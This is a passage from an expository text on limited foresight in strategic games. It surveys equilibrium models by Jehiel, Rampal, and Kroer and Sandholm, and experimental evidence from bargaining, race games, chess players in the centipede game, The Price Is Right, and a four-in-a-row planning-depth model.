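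Someone who sees one step beyond the current one starts by going up, planning to go up again and collect the $2. At the second step, the person can also see the third, and goes down because going up is now worth $1.50 in total and going down is worth $2. Jehiel argued that after enough repetitions, this person would notice that they always go down at the second step and would abandon the plan. They would then forecast that going up at the first step pays nothing at that step or the next, and would still be unable to predict the third. If they value the third step at the average of its payoffs, 50 cents, taking the $1 at the start looks better. The person then earns $1 with a correct forecast, less than the $2 earned with the mistaken plan.

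*Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (Jehiel, 1995) studies two players who each forecast only a limited number of moves ahead. They take turns forever, each action stays in force until the same player moves again, and each period's payoffs depend on the two actions in force. For each action they might choose, player 1 forecasts the next n₁ moves, including their own, and player 2 forecasts the next n₂. Each player picks the action with the best average payoff over their forecast, ignoring any payoffs beyond it. In equilibrium every forecast is correct, even those about what would follow an action that the player never takes. Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that the forecasts repeat in cycles.

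Players in this model only need to have learned what the other does, not how far the other sees or what the other wants. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) describes how they might learn this. Each player considers a finite list of forecasting rules and trusts a rule less whenever it fails to match what happened. Players also occasionally choose at random by mistake. Without these mistakes, a false belief about a move that nobody makes could survive indefinitely. As the mistakes become rarer, play almost always ends up in one of the 1995 equilibria. This justifies the assumption of correct forecasts for people who have played a game many times, but not for beginners.

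Assuming that players forecast correctly makes a large difference in the centipede game. If Ben correctly forecasts at move 4 that Anna will take at move 5, he takes at move 4 instead. Anna forecasts that and takes at move 3, and so on back to move 1. Players who see only one reply ahead therefore reach the same result as backward induction, provided they forecast that reply correctly. Jehiel noted the same result for a shorter game of this type. In Mantovani's model, short foresight prolongs the game only because the players misjudge what will happen next.

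Longer foresight can also hurt when the opponent adapts to it. In an example from the 1995 paper, Anna chooses between U and D, and Ben between L and R, with these payoffs in each period:

| | Ben plays L | Ben plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays U | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |
| Anna plays D | Anna 3, Ben 5 | Anna 1, Ben 6 |

Ben looks one period ahead. If Anna looks only at the current period, she answers R with U, which earns her 2 instead of 1, and answers L with D. Ben could earn 6 by playing R against D, but he knows that she would then switch to U and he would get 2 in the next period. He would earn 8 over the two periods, compared with 10 if he played L in both while Anna played D. So he keeps playing L, and Anna earns 3 in every period.

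If Anna has perfect foresight, she no longer switches to U after R. She correctly expects Ben to return to L on his next move whatever she does, and D followed by L gives her 1 + 3, while U followed by L gives her 2 + 1. Ben exploits this by alternating between L and R, so her average falls to 2 and his rises from 5 to 5.5. Anna's short-sightedness had protected her because it made her retaliate. Jehiel stressed that this is unrelated to the pathology that Nau and Beal found in deep search, which comes from evaluation errors. Anna's forecasts are all correct, and she does worse because Ben changes his behaviour. In games like chess, a switch to perfect foresight cannot hurt a player whose opponent also has it, but Jehiel had no general result for smaller increases in foresight or for a short-sighted opponent.

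Short foresight can even sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard theory of the endlessly repeated game, permanent defection is always an equilibrium. *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) assumes instead that players correctly forecast only a limited number of rounds, and that their assessment of later rounds depends on a "state of mind" that varies at random. Jehiel's *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (1998) also treats a player's vague view of the distant future as random. In the 2001 model, limited foresight can lead to permanent cooperation, and permanent defection cannot occur. Mantovani adds that full cooperation can arise when players discount the future at an intermediate rate. Jehiel's result depends on the random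 assessment of later rounds as well as on short foresight, so it does not show that short-sighted people in general will cooperate.

### Not knowing how far the other player sees

Mantovani's players assume that the next player sees slightly less than they do, while Jehiel's players need only know what the other will do. In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022), each player has one of several levels of foresight and does not know the other's. Players choose the best strategy they can see, given their beliefs about the opponent, and update those beliefs as the game goes on.

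An earlier paper, Rampal's *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (2020), applied the model to a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player just removed. Before play begins, each player chooses to go first or second, and one of the two choices, picked at random, takes effect. A player earns 500 points for winning from first position, 200 for winning from second position, and 50 for losing. The model replaces unseen play with the midpoint between the largest and smallest payoffs still possible.

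Rampal considers three kinds of player. A player with no foresight plays at random until four items or fewer remain, then plays correctly. A player with nearly full foresight plays perfectly once the order is settled, but cannot see to the end of the game when choosing who goes first. To this player, going first looks worth 275, the midpoint of 500 and 50, and going second looks worth 125, so they choose to go first, which is the losing position. A player with full foresight knows that going second wins 200 for certain.

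The player with full foresight might still prefer to go first, removing one item to leave eight and hoping for an error. The opponent's only correct reply is to remove three, so an opponent with no foresight goes wrong two times in three. Going first is worth 500 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/3 = 350 against that opponent and 50 against anyone else. It is therefore worthwhile if the player thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the opponent has no foresight.

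Watching an opponent play can move a player's belief about them across such a threshold. Rampal used a version with 13 items, in which an opponent without foresight has to find two correct moves, so going first is worthwhile if the chance of facing such an opponent is at least 37.5%. Before this game, the player sees how the opponent did in a similar game against a computer that never errs. In that earlier game, the human decides who goes first, and a win pays the same whether they go first or second. In the model, someone with no foresight beats the computer one time in 18, someone with nearly full foresight half the time, and someone with full foresight always.

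Suppose a player initially puts the chances of the three types at 20%, 40% and 40%. If the opponent lost to the computer, the chance that they have no foresight rises to 49%, and the player should go first. If the opponent beat the computer, that chance falls to 2%, and the player should go second. The best move in the same position therefore depends on what the opponent did earlier, even though the correct move against perfect play stays the same.

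### Exploiting a short-sighted opponent

Choosing a move gets harder when players also have hidden information, as in poker. A poker position has no value of its own, because the value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet with. A player who bets only with good hands reveals when they have one, so a good player has to balance their choices across all the hands they could hold.

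In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) studied how a fully rational player should act against an opponent who looks only k moves ahead, in games where players see only part of the position. The limited player uses an evaluation function that assigns a number to every position. She knows how the rational player tends to play, weighs the positions she might be in by their probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected evaluation k moves later. She may change her plan at her next move, when she can see one level further.

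Kroer and Sandholm consider two kinds of solution. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player wants to change strategy given the other's. In a commitment, the rational player fixes a strategy first and the limited player responds to it. They concentrate on commitment because the limited player would have to reason about the whole game to find her part of a Nash equilibrium, which they assume she cannot do.

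The best commitment is easy to compute if the limited player has no missing information, looks one move ahead, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or in the way that hurts the rational player most. The limited player's preferred moves then depend only on her own evaluation, so the rational player can list them in advance and plan around them. If she looks two moves ahead, her choice also depends on what she expects the rational player to do next. The rational player must then choose a strategy partly for its effect on hers, and the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is also NP-hard if information is hidden from her.

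Planning against a limited player is harder when that player breaks ties in the rational player's favour than when it breaks them against the rational player, because the rational player has to work out which of the many combinations of favourable tie-breaks would help most. In the favourable case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution better than 7/8 of the best possible, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

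In chess, as in Nim, a player with a perfect evaluation would need to search only one ply, but Kroer and Sandholm show that this does not carry over to games with hidden information. In their experiments, a limited player whose evaluation gave the expected values of positions under some equilibrium often obtained the same result as a perfect player, but they proved that such an evaluation is not enough in general. Later poker programs avoid relying on a single estimate of how the rest of the game will go. Pluribus, the first program to beat the best humans at poker with more than two players, lets each player choose among several ways of continuing at the edge of the search, so it does not assume that an opponent will continue in the one way that suits it.

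All of this requires the exploiter to know the limited player's evaluation. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that if the exploiter has it wrong, the limited player may exploit the exploiter instead. They consider the theory most useful against opponents who are unlikely to set such traps, for example people who dodge train fares.

### Two explanations that don't need a horizon

Economists have two popular explanations for why people fail to play like perfect reasoners, and neither limits how far ahead a player sees. Level-k reasoning limits how many rounds a player spends thinking about what the other player thinks. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Economists first applied the idea to games in which both players choose at the same time, and Ho and Su later adapted it to games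 with several stages, including the centipede game.

Quantal response equilibrium assumes instead that everyone makes mistakes, and costly ones less often. In the version for sequential games, which McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1998, a player who can take or pass passes with probability

e^(λ × value of passing) / (e^(λ × value of passing) + e^(λ × value of taking))

The number λ measures how precisely players choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and when λ is large they almost always choose the better option. The model is an equilibrium because players correctly calculate the value of each option, taking into account everyone's future mistakes, including their own.

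Both explanations fit the usual finding that people pass for a while in the centipede game. In the game above, with λ set to 1 per dollar, Anna passes at move 1 with a probability of 75%. The probabilities of passing at the next four moves are 77%, 63%, 24% and 4%, and at move 6 Ben passes less than 1% of the time. Early passing is sensible here because there is a decent chance that the other player will pass too.

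Level-k reasoning gives an even closer match to limited foresight. A level-1 Anna passes at every move, because a Ben who moves at random might let her reach $25.60. A level-1 Ben takes at move 6. A level-2 Anna expects this and takes at move 5. The table shows where the game ends when both players have the same number of plies of foresight in Mantovani's model, or the same level in level-k reasoning.

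| Plies of foresight, or level | Foresight, average as stand-in | Foresight, smallest payoff as stand-in | Level-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 6 | Move 1 | Move 6 |
| 2 | Move 5 | Move 1 | Move 5 |
| 3 | Move 4 | Move 1 | Move 4 |
| 4 | Move 3 | Move 1 | Move 3 |
| 5 | Move 2 | Move 1 | Move 2 |
| 6 | Move 1 | Move 1 | Move 1 |

An economist who saw only where these games ended could not tell level-k players from short-sighted players who use the average. Beliefs about kindness add another ambiguity. Rampal points out that believing an opponent is generous can justify the same choice as believing the opponent is bad at backward induction.

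The take-away game is more useful because the winner gets the whole prize. Once the order of play is settled, the correct move is best whatever the opponent does next. A player of level 1 or higher therefore never errs, while a level-0 player is as likely to err near the end as near the beginning, except when so few items remain that there are fewer moves to choose from. Players with limited foresight should err early in the game but not once they can see the end. Errors that die out towards the end would therefore be evidence against level-k.

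Fewer errors late in the game would not rule out quantal response, which predicts the same pattern. A player who makes a mistake far from the end loses little if the opponent may well err in return, whereas a mistake near the end usually loses the whole prize. One way to distinguish quantal response from limited foresight is to multiply all the payoffs by ten. With the same λ, quantal response predicts fewer mistakes, while a player with a fixed horizon who uses averages or midpoints of later payoffs would choose exactly as before. This test is less clear under Mantovani's model, which lets higher stakes lengthen a player's foresight.

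Another test is whether an opponent's earlier moves affect how people play. They should in Rampal's model, but not in the usual form of quantal response, where players cannot infer from those moves that the opponent is especially error-prone. Mantovani suggests placing a small prize partway through a race to a larger one, off the winning path. Players who cannot yet see the final prize should concentrate on the small one first. Because a confident player might go after both, he also lets players bet on which prizes they will win, to reveal their aims.

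Changes of plan can also help distinguish level-k reasoning from search with a moving horizon. In its simplest form, level-k reasoning gives a player a complete plan for the game, but a player with a moving horizon may abandon a plan when new positions come into view, even if the opponent has done exactly what the player expected.

People may also look only a short way ahead and make random mistakes. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2024) found that a quantal response model with limited foresight explained game-show contestants' choices well. Many contestants seemed to consider only how to beat the next contestant.

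## Laboratory games in which the right answer is known

When a game is short enough to solve, an experimenter knows the correct choice at every turn and can count how often people miss it. Explaining why is harder, because a player who departs from backward induction may be unable to do the calculation, may be generous, or may expect the other player to make a mistake.

### Bargaining over five dollars

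In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) tried to separate these causes with the three-round bargaining game from the previous section, in which $5 shrinks by half each time the players fail to agree. Perfect reasoners would open by offering $1.25, and an equal split would be $2.50. Participants offered $2.11 on average.

That looks like a compromise between self-interest and fairness. To test this, the experimenters had people bargain with computer players ("robots") that they were told played perfectly. Nobody has a reason to be fair to a program, and a program that plays perfectly does not reject a low offer out of resentment. Theories that explain high offers by a dislike of inequality, or by a wish to repay kindness and punish meanness, therefore predict that offers to robots will drop to $1.25. They dropped only to $1.84. After the experimenters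 taught people backward induction, the average offer to robots fell to $1.22.

The average fell by 89 cents in total, 27 cents from replacing people with robots and 62 cents from teaching. Fairness may account for less than the 27 cents, because using robots also removed any doubt about whether the other side would reason correctly.

The software also recorded which sums people looked at, in what order and for how long. Someone using backward induction needs the last round's $1.25 first, then the second round's $2.50, then the first round's $5. So does someone who solves the game and then offers the other player more out of fairness. Untrained people did not look at the sums in that order or for long enough to do the calculation, so most of them cannot have solved the game and then been generous. The working-paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* attributes most of the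 gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness.

Trained people also bargained with untrained ones. Offers ended up about halfway between $1.25, the theory's answer, and $2.11, so teaching one side the theory was not enough to bring offers down to $1.25. That is what one would expect if untrained bargainers think $1.25 is an insult and trained ones have to allow for it.

### Racing to a number

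In the race game, two players take turns adding to a running total, and whoever reaches the target wins. In the version called the Game of 21, the total starts at 0 and each player adds 1 or 2. A player who brings the total to 18 wins, because the opponent can only make it 19 or 20. Whoever reaches 15 can get to 18 whatever the opponent adds, and in the same way 3, 6, 9 and 12 each let a player reach the next multiple of 3. The second player can therefore always win by answering 1 with 2 and 2 with 1. If players may add anything from 1 to k, the winning totals lie k + 1 apart, counting back from the target.

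As in the take-away game, the winner gets the whole prize, so a wrong move is a mistake rather than an attempt to share the prize. But this game is easier than most that backward induction can solve, because players need to find only their own chain of totals and can ignore which reply is best for the opponent.

*Epiphany in the game of 21* (Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler, 2010) studies the moment when players realise that the game has a solution. Some people first played a version with a target of 6, where the only intermediate total they needed to find was 3, and others started with 21. Those who began with the small game were more likely to realise that the large one could be solved, and then to solve it. Only about 14% of players played the game correctly from the first move of the first round.

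Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, measured how near the end people must be before they play correctly. Their 72 players, in pairs, took turns moving a marker one, two or three steps from position 1 towards position 15. Whoever reached 15 won. A player who lands on 11, 7 or 3 can force a win, by the same reasoning as before. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the player who won more received $20.

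From position 8, 9 or 10, the right move is to go to 11. To prove that by search, a player has to look three plies ahead, to their own move, the opponent's reply and their winning move. From 4, 5 or 6 the proof takes five plies, and from 1 or 2 it takes seven.

| Marker on | Plies needed to prove the right move | Errors in rounds 1 to 10 | Errors in rounds 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13 or 14 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
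| 8, 9 or 10 | 3 | 9% | 1% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 52% | 12% |

On the first move of the first round, seven plies from the end, 59% of players went wrong. A player choosing at random from 1 or 2 would err two times in three, so they were doing little better than guessing.

A limited horizon predicts this pattern, but level-k reasoning does not. Players could improve over the 20 rounds without searching further. A player who has learned that 11 is a losing position for whoever must move from it can treat 11 as the end of the game, and then needs to search only three plies to find the right move from 4, 5 or 6. The order in which the errors disappeared fits this account. On average, players made their last mistake from positions 8 to 10 in the second round or earlier, from 4 to 6 around the fifth, and from 1 or 2 around the eighth. In the final round, players made one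 error in 145 moves.

Gneezy and colleagues also asked 16 other people to think aloud as they played. One of them solved the game backward before making a move. The rest started by trial and error, and several worked forward through more possible continuations than they could keep track of. They dropped some, often by assuming that the opponent would make the move that let them win. For everyone who started by trial and error, the turning point was finding the marker on 11 and realising that whoever had to move would lose. In later rounds they applied the same reasoning to 7 and then, more slowly, to 3. Four of the 16 never mentioned in ten rounds that 3 was a losing position.

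Even players who had made their last error did not quite follow textbook backward induction, which replaces a solved part of the game with its value so that the player can forget about it. If they had, a move from 4 would have taken them no longer than a move from 12. Their average thinking time was instead 4.0 seconds on positions 12 to 14, 6.6 seconds on 8 to 10 and 8.2 seconds on 7. People in the talk-aloud sessions explained that they took longer because they went through the whole chain of moves again each time to check that it still worked.

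Players transferred what they had learned to a new game. Of the 72 players, 52 went on to a longer game with 17 positions and steps of up to four, in which the totals to reach are 12, 7 and 2, so the old numbers were useless. In the first five rounds, these players erred 33% of the time from the earliest positions, compared with 52% in the first half of the original game, although a random move was now more likely to be wrong. After the sixth round, nobody made a mistake.

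In his test, Mantovani placed a small prize off the winning path. Most of his players worked out how to win the small prize before the final one, and because of the small prize they stayed off the winning path longer than players in the ordinary race did. Only a small fraction came close to perfect play. Mantovani also ran experiments with the centipede game and with a game in which people formed links in a network, and he concluded from all three experiments that most people look between two and four steps ahead. The players in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, who were fairly reliable at three plies and poor at five before they had practised, fit that range.

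### Chess players and the centipede

By backward induction, the first player in the centipede game should take the money at once. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2017) systematically reviewed the experiments and found that people often cooperate instead, except under certain extreme conditions. Two teams of economists gave the game to tournament chess players, who might be expected to reason backward better than anyone, and got opposite results.

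Both teams used a six-move game in which the first player, White, can stop at once with $4 and leave Black $1. If both players pass throughout, White ends up with $256 and Black with $64. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of chess players stopped on the first move. A course page, *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), goes over their data on 211 pairs at tournaments in Benasque, León and Sestao in Spain. All 26 Grandmasters (the highest title in chess) and 76% of International Masters (the second highest) stopped immediately, compared with 7.5% of a group of university students.

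Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) copied this field experiment as closely as they could, recruiting 206 players at two American tournaments in 2008, the Chicago Open and the World Open in Philadelphia. The final version of their working paper, *Checkmate*, appeared in 2011.

| | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who played the centipede game | 211 | 102 |
| Stopped on the first move | 69% | 3.9% |
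| Grandmasters who stopped on the first move | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

Palacios-Huerta and Volij argued that backward induction is second nature to expert chess players and that experts expect it of each other. In their laboratory experiment, which *Field Centipedes*, an earlier version of the paper, describes in more detail, people played the centipede game ten times. Chess players who faced each other soon settled on stopping immediately. Students who faced each other did not, but immediate stopping became ten times as common when students faced chess players. The students had not become better at reasoning, so their beliefs about the opponent must have changed. Rampal notes that the students may have expected other students to be kinder than chess experts.

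The best choice in this game depends on how the opponent is likely to play. If White passes and then stops at the next opportunity, White gets $16 if Black has passed in between and $2 if Black has stopped. That beats the sure $4 from stopping at once whenever Black passes with a probability above one in seven. At the American tournaments, 90% of the Black players passed at their first turn, and White players who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average, far more than the $4 they would have received by stopping.

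Passing may have been profitable even in Spain. Eleven International Masters and Federation Masters (the next title down) passed as White. Black stopped the game against eight of them, and the other three collected $16 each. The eleven made $5.82 on average, a little more than the $4 they had turned down. Eleven games are too few to prove much, but they cast doubt on whether the masters who stopped all made the most profitable choice.

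Neither study shows why one set of chess players expected cooperation and the other did not. The American players also played race games, but these don't explain the difference, because only 1.9% of the pairs who played the centipede game first stopped at once. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament chess has its own habits of cooperation. They heard that players sometimes agree on a draw in advance when it suits both, or arrange to split the prize money 60–40 whoever wins. One Grandmaster, who reached the end of the game, said he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust this opponent, who was his friend. Of the Black players who got to the sixth move, 37% also reached the end, although passing there meant giving up $64 for certain and no belief about the opponent could justify it.

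### Racing to 100

Levitt and colleagues also had each pair of chess players race to 100, to measure backward induction without the influence of kindness or beliefs about the opponent. In one version players could add 1 to 9 on each turn, so the winning totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on. In the other they could add 1 to 10, and the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. A pair had solved the game once one player reached a winning total and then hit every later one.

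In the version with round numbers, 57% of games were solved at 10, the earliest possible point. In the other version, only 13% were solved at the first opportunity, and nearly two thirds remained unsolved until 78 or later. The two games call for the same reasoning, so a player who had fully worked out one would have had no trouble with the other. Levitt and colleagues think the round numbers made the solution easier to spot. A player soon suspects a pattern when an opponent lands on 60, 70 and 80, but not on 56, 67 and 78.

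Players who didn't see the answer at the start seldom found it partway through the game. Some players came within reach of a winning total while the game was still unsolved, and the next table shows how many of them solved it at that point.

| Plies needed to prove the move | Adding 1 to 9 | Adding 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% (at 90) | 75% (at 89) |
| 5 | 24% (at 80) | 20% (at 78) |
| 7 | 9% (at 70) | 5% (at 67) |

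These figures leave out the players who had already solved the game, so they understate what chess players can do. Most of the others, many of them titled players, could see three plies ahead in a game of adding numbers, but few could see five. Many of the same people calculate much longer lines on a chessboard. Strength at chess made only a modest difference. In the version with round numbers, half the Grandmasters and 37% of the untitled players rated below 2000 solved the game at their first chance. Levitt and colleagues connect this with de Groot's finding that chess players have difficulty carrying their skill over to unfamiliar settings. A horizon estimated from chess moves may therefore reflect chess knowledge as much as any general capacity to look ahead.

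How well players did also depended on what they had just played. Those who had already played the round-number version solved the harder race by the time the count reached 12 about 29% of the time, twice as often as those who had not. Among pairs who played the centipede game first, 6% solved the harder race on the first move, compared with 20% of those who started with a race. Levitt and colleagues suspect that the centipede game had made people think about cooperation, though they say players may just have been tired.

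Fifteen players made no mistake in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. The two who reached the last move also passed, giving away $64. The 15 stopped on 17% of the turns where they could have, and the players who showed no skill at backward induction also passed very often. Passing in the centipede game is therefore poor evidence of a short horizon.

### Taking advantage of a weak opponent

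In chess, a strong player may set a trap that only a weak opponent would fall into. The race game leaves this out, but Rampal included it by using the nine-item take-away game from the previous section, in which a win from the losing first position earns 500 points instead of 200.

The first experiment had 154 participants at Ohio State University. For 12 rounds, 74 of them practised the game among themselves while the other 80 did something unrelated. At the start of practice 78% of the trainees asked to go first, and by the end 3% did, because they had learned that going second wins. Rampal then mixed the two groups for eight rounds and told each player whether the opponent had practised.

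The trained players went back to choosing first position more often when they faced a novice, deliberately gambling that the novice would make a mistake. They won in all 15 cases where a novice or fellow trainee made a mistake that gave them a winning position. In the first two mixed rounds, the gamble earned slightly more points on average than the safe choice, 216 to 194. After that, the novices had learned enough that the gamble was no longer worthwhile, and the trained players gradually gave it up. Generosity cannot explain this pattern, as it might in the centipede game, because only one player can win.

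In a second experiment, with 102 new participants and 13 items, the trained players were not told who was experienced and saw only how their opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer that never made mistakes. They chose to go first more often when the opponent had lost to the computer, and the players who had done best against the computer themselves responded most to this information. So people who understand a game can infer from a few moves that someone else does not, and adjust their own choices.

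The errors again clustered far from the end. In the first four rounds of practice, trainees made the wrong move about 35% of the time with seven or eight items left, where the proof takes four plies, and about 2% of the time with four left, where it takes two. When every move was losing, Rampal's participants also tended to remove a single item, a habit that no model he tested fully explains. Removing one item makes sense with nine left, because it keeps a short-sighted opponent as far from the end as possible. But participants also did it with five left, where even the most short-sighted player in his model can see the end.

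Rampal compared three models by how probable each made the observed choices. The scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a better fit.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight, with uncertainty about the opponent's | −924 | −944 |
| Level-k | −947 | −1,112 |
| Quantal response | −949 | −1,489 |

Rampal's limited-foresight model outperformed the others in both experiments. In the first, its lead over quantal response was barely significant, and quantal response did better for pairs in which both players were novices. The second experiment separates the models more clearly because quantal response, as Rampal applied it, gives players no way to learn from an opponent's earlier result. In the level-k model, players never err once the order of play is settled, so every mistake has to go into a catch-all error term, and 57% of the observations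 in the second experiment contained a mistake. In the fitted foresight model for that experiment, half the players could see the whole game, 38% could see all of it except the advantage of going second, and 12% had no foresight.

### A wheel, three contestants and a car

Laboratory stakes are small and the tasks are unfamiliar, so critics can argue that people would think harder if it mattered more. Klein Teeselink and colleagues tested this objection with data from the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants play a short game that backward induction solves. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. Each may stop after one spin or add a second, and a total above 100 loses. The contestant closest to 100 advances to a final for prizes such as cars and holidays, worth tens of thousands of dollars on average. The researchers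 collected 10,071 of these games, dating back to 1979.

Suppose the first contestant spins 60. A simple calculation, which ignores the show's cash bonuses and treats a tie as an even chance, gives these probabilities of winning:

| | Stop at 60 | Spin again |
|---|---|---|
| If one rival were left to play | 34% | 26% |
| With two rivals left to play | 12% | 19% |

For most of the prize values in the sample, the first contestant should stop only at 70 or more, while a second contestant who is already in the lead should stop at 55 or 60. A first contestant who thinks only about the next rival will therefore stop at some scores where one who thinks about both rivals would spin again.

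First contestants did make mistakes, and almost all of them consisted of stopping too soon. Second contestants erred in both directions about equally often. This difference is what allowed the researchers to tell several explanations apart:

- If people merely made random errors of evaluation, as in quantal response, the model should fit both contestants. It described the second contestant well but missed most of the first contestant's early stopping.
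- People may prefer losing because a rival beat them to losing because they spun themselves over 100, a tendency known as omission bias. Rafael Tenorio and Timothy Cason had favoured this explanation in 2002, after studying a much smaller sample from 1994 and 1995. It improves the fit for first contestants, but it also predicts that second contestants will stop too soon, and on the whole they don't.
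- If people look one contestant ahead, first contestants will stop too soon. Second contestants will have no such bias, because for them the next contestant is the last and looking one step ahead is full backward induction.

A model that combined random errors with this short horizon fitted the choices of both. The estimated share of contestants who considered only the next rival was about 41%.

The show's producers choose the contestants, who decide in front of an audience, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other settings. But the stakes were far higher than in a laboratory, and most contestants had presumably watched others play before their own turn. That experience seems to have helped, though slowly. Over four successive periods, the estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell each time, from 65% to 18%. Among second contestants, who never needed to look more than one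 rival ahead, the error rate showed no clear trend.

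## Working out what people search from the moves they play

Because a race game is short and the same positions keep coming up, an experimenter can see how far from the end people start making mistakes. In larger games, most positions after the opening occur only once, and two people who play the same move may have searched different lines.

Researchers build a simulated player with adjustable settings for how much of the game tree it searches and how it evaluates positions. They then look for the settings that make it play most like a particular person and treat these as an estimate of how that person searches.

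### Recognition or search

Psychologists argued for decades about whether experts win because they see more on the board or because they look further ahead. Both sides accepted that people search selectively, as de Groot's chess master did. De Groot thought grandmasters noticed promising moves sooner than strong amateurs but did not look much further ahead.

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced far more pieces than weaker players did when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. Rautureau and Piette (2025), in *CogniPlay*, describe a chunk as a group of pieces connected by attack, defence, closeness, or a shared colour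 or type. If a familiar chunk brings a good move to mind, the master has less to calculate.

Dennis Holding and Neil Charness put more weight on search. Holding and a colleague gave players scrambled positions and asked them to choose a move as well as remember the board. The stronger players remembered no more than the weaker ones but still chose better moves, so chess skill must depend on more than memory for familiar patterns. Charness found that stronger players searched more deeply. According to Rautureau and Piette, average search depth levels off at 4.8 to 5.3 plies in players rated about 2000. If so, deeper search may help explain improvement from beginner to expert, but not from expert to grandmaster.

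Game results could not settle the dispute, because a better evaluation can make up for a shallower search. Memory tests don't involve choosing a move, and people who think aloud may leave things out. Nobody had a model that predicted individual chess players' moves accurately enough to measure search and evaluation separately.

### A simulated player for four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, so nobody can search all of it in their head.

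The simulated player uses a static evaluation that counts patterns. It gives a weight to each pair of adjacent pieces, each pair with a gap, each three-in-a-row and each completed four, and counts a pair or a three only if the remaining squares needed for a four are empty. It also rewards pieces near the centre. For a position s, the value to Black is

V(s) = w₀ × (Black's centre score − White's centre score) + Σ wᵢ × (c_B × Black's count of pattern i − c_W × White's count of pattern i) + random noise

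The multiplier c is 1 for the player who has just moved and C for the player whose turn it is. A player about to move can complete a three-in-a-row and win at once, but the opponent can block it if the player has to wait.

Choosing a move works like this:

1. With a small probability, the simulated player skips everything below and moves at random.
2. Otherwise it drops each pattern on the board with probability δ and ignores the dropped ones for the whole of this decision.
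3. It evaluates the position after every legal move and discards any move whose value is more than a threshold θ below the best.
4. It follows the line that currently looks best for both sides to its end, evaluates and discards moves there as in step 3, and carries the result back by minimax.
5. After each round of searching it stops with probability γ and plays the move with the highest value. If it does not stop, it returns to step 4.

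Computer scientists call this best-first search. The paper illustrates it with a position where Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The search examines the first, finds a White reply that cuts its value to 0.3, and switches to the other. It spends most of its effort on promising lines, so the tree is deep in some places and shallow in others, unlike the fixed-depth tree in Shannon's procedure.

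Step 2 allows for mistakes that a depth limit cannot explain. Someone who sees five plies ahead may still fail to notice that the opponent has three in a row, and the simulated player will make the same blunder if it drops that pattern. Van Opheusden and colleagues interpret these omissions as lapses of attention.

### From moves to planning depth

The model has ten settings: the five weights, C, θ, γ, δ and the probability of a random move. It involves so much randomness that no convenient formula gives the probability of a particular move. The researchers estimated that probability by running the model repeatedly in the same position until it produced the person's move. The more attempts this takes, the less probable the move is under those settings. A computer then searched for the settings that made the person's moves, taken together, most probable, which took about an hour per player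 on 20 processor cores.

The positions that reveal most about search offer several reasonable moves whose merits emerge only later. In many other positions, a player who only evaluates the next position would choose the same square as one who searches deeply. In one of the paper's examples, a version of the model with no search prefers a losing move, while the full model prefers a drawing one because of a forced sequence ten moves long. If a person keeps choosing correctly in positions like this, the best-fitting settings will include a lot of search. If the person also sometimes misses immediate wins, the fit will need a high δ.

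Planning depth is the number of plies in the line that looks best for both sides when the search stops. To calculate it for a person, the researchers ran the model with that person's settings ten times in each of 5,482 positions and averaged the lengths. They used the same positions for everyone, so depth can't differ between two people just because one faced harder choices. Depth therefore summarizes the fitted settings, mainly the stopping probability, γ. Across the fits, it correlated at −0.87 with γ and only −0.21 with the threshold for discarding moves.

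### How well the model predicts behaviour

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. The researchers fitted the model to four fifths of each person's moves and used it to predict the other fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until they had predicted every move. The model predicted 40.8% of the moves correctly. Picking an empty square at random would succeed one time in 36 on an empty board and one time in 18 on a half-full one.

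Van Opheusden and colleagues also tried 22 variants of the model. It fit clearly worse when they removed the pattern-based evaluation, the search or the tendency to overlook patterns. The full model fit people's moves better than one that always chose a correct move and broke ties at random, so it captures something about people's preferences and mistakes as well as the quality of the moves.

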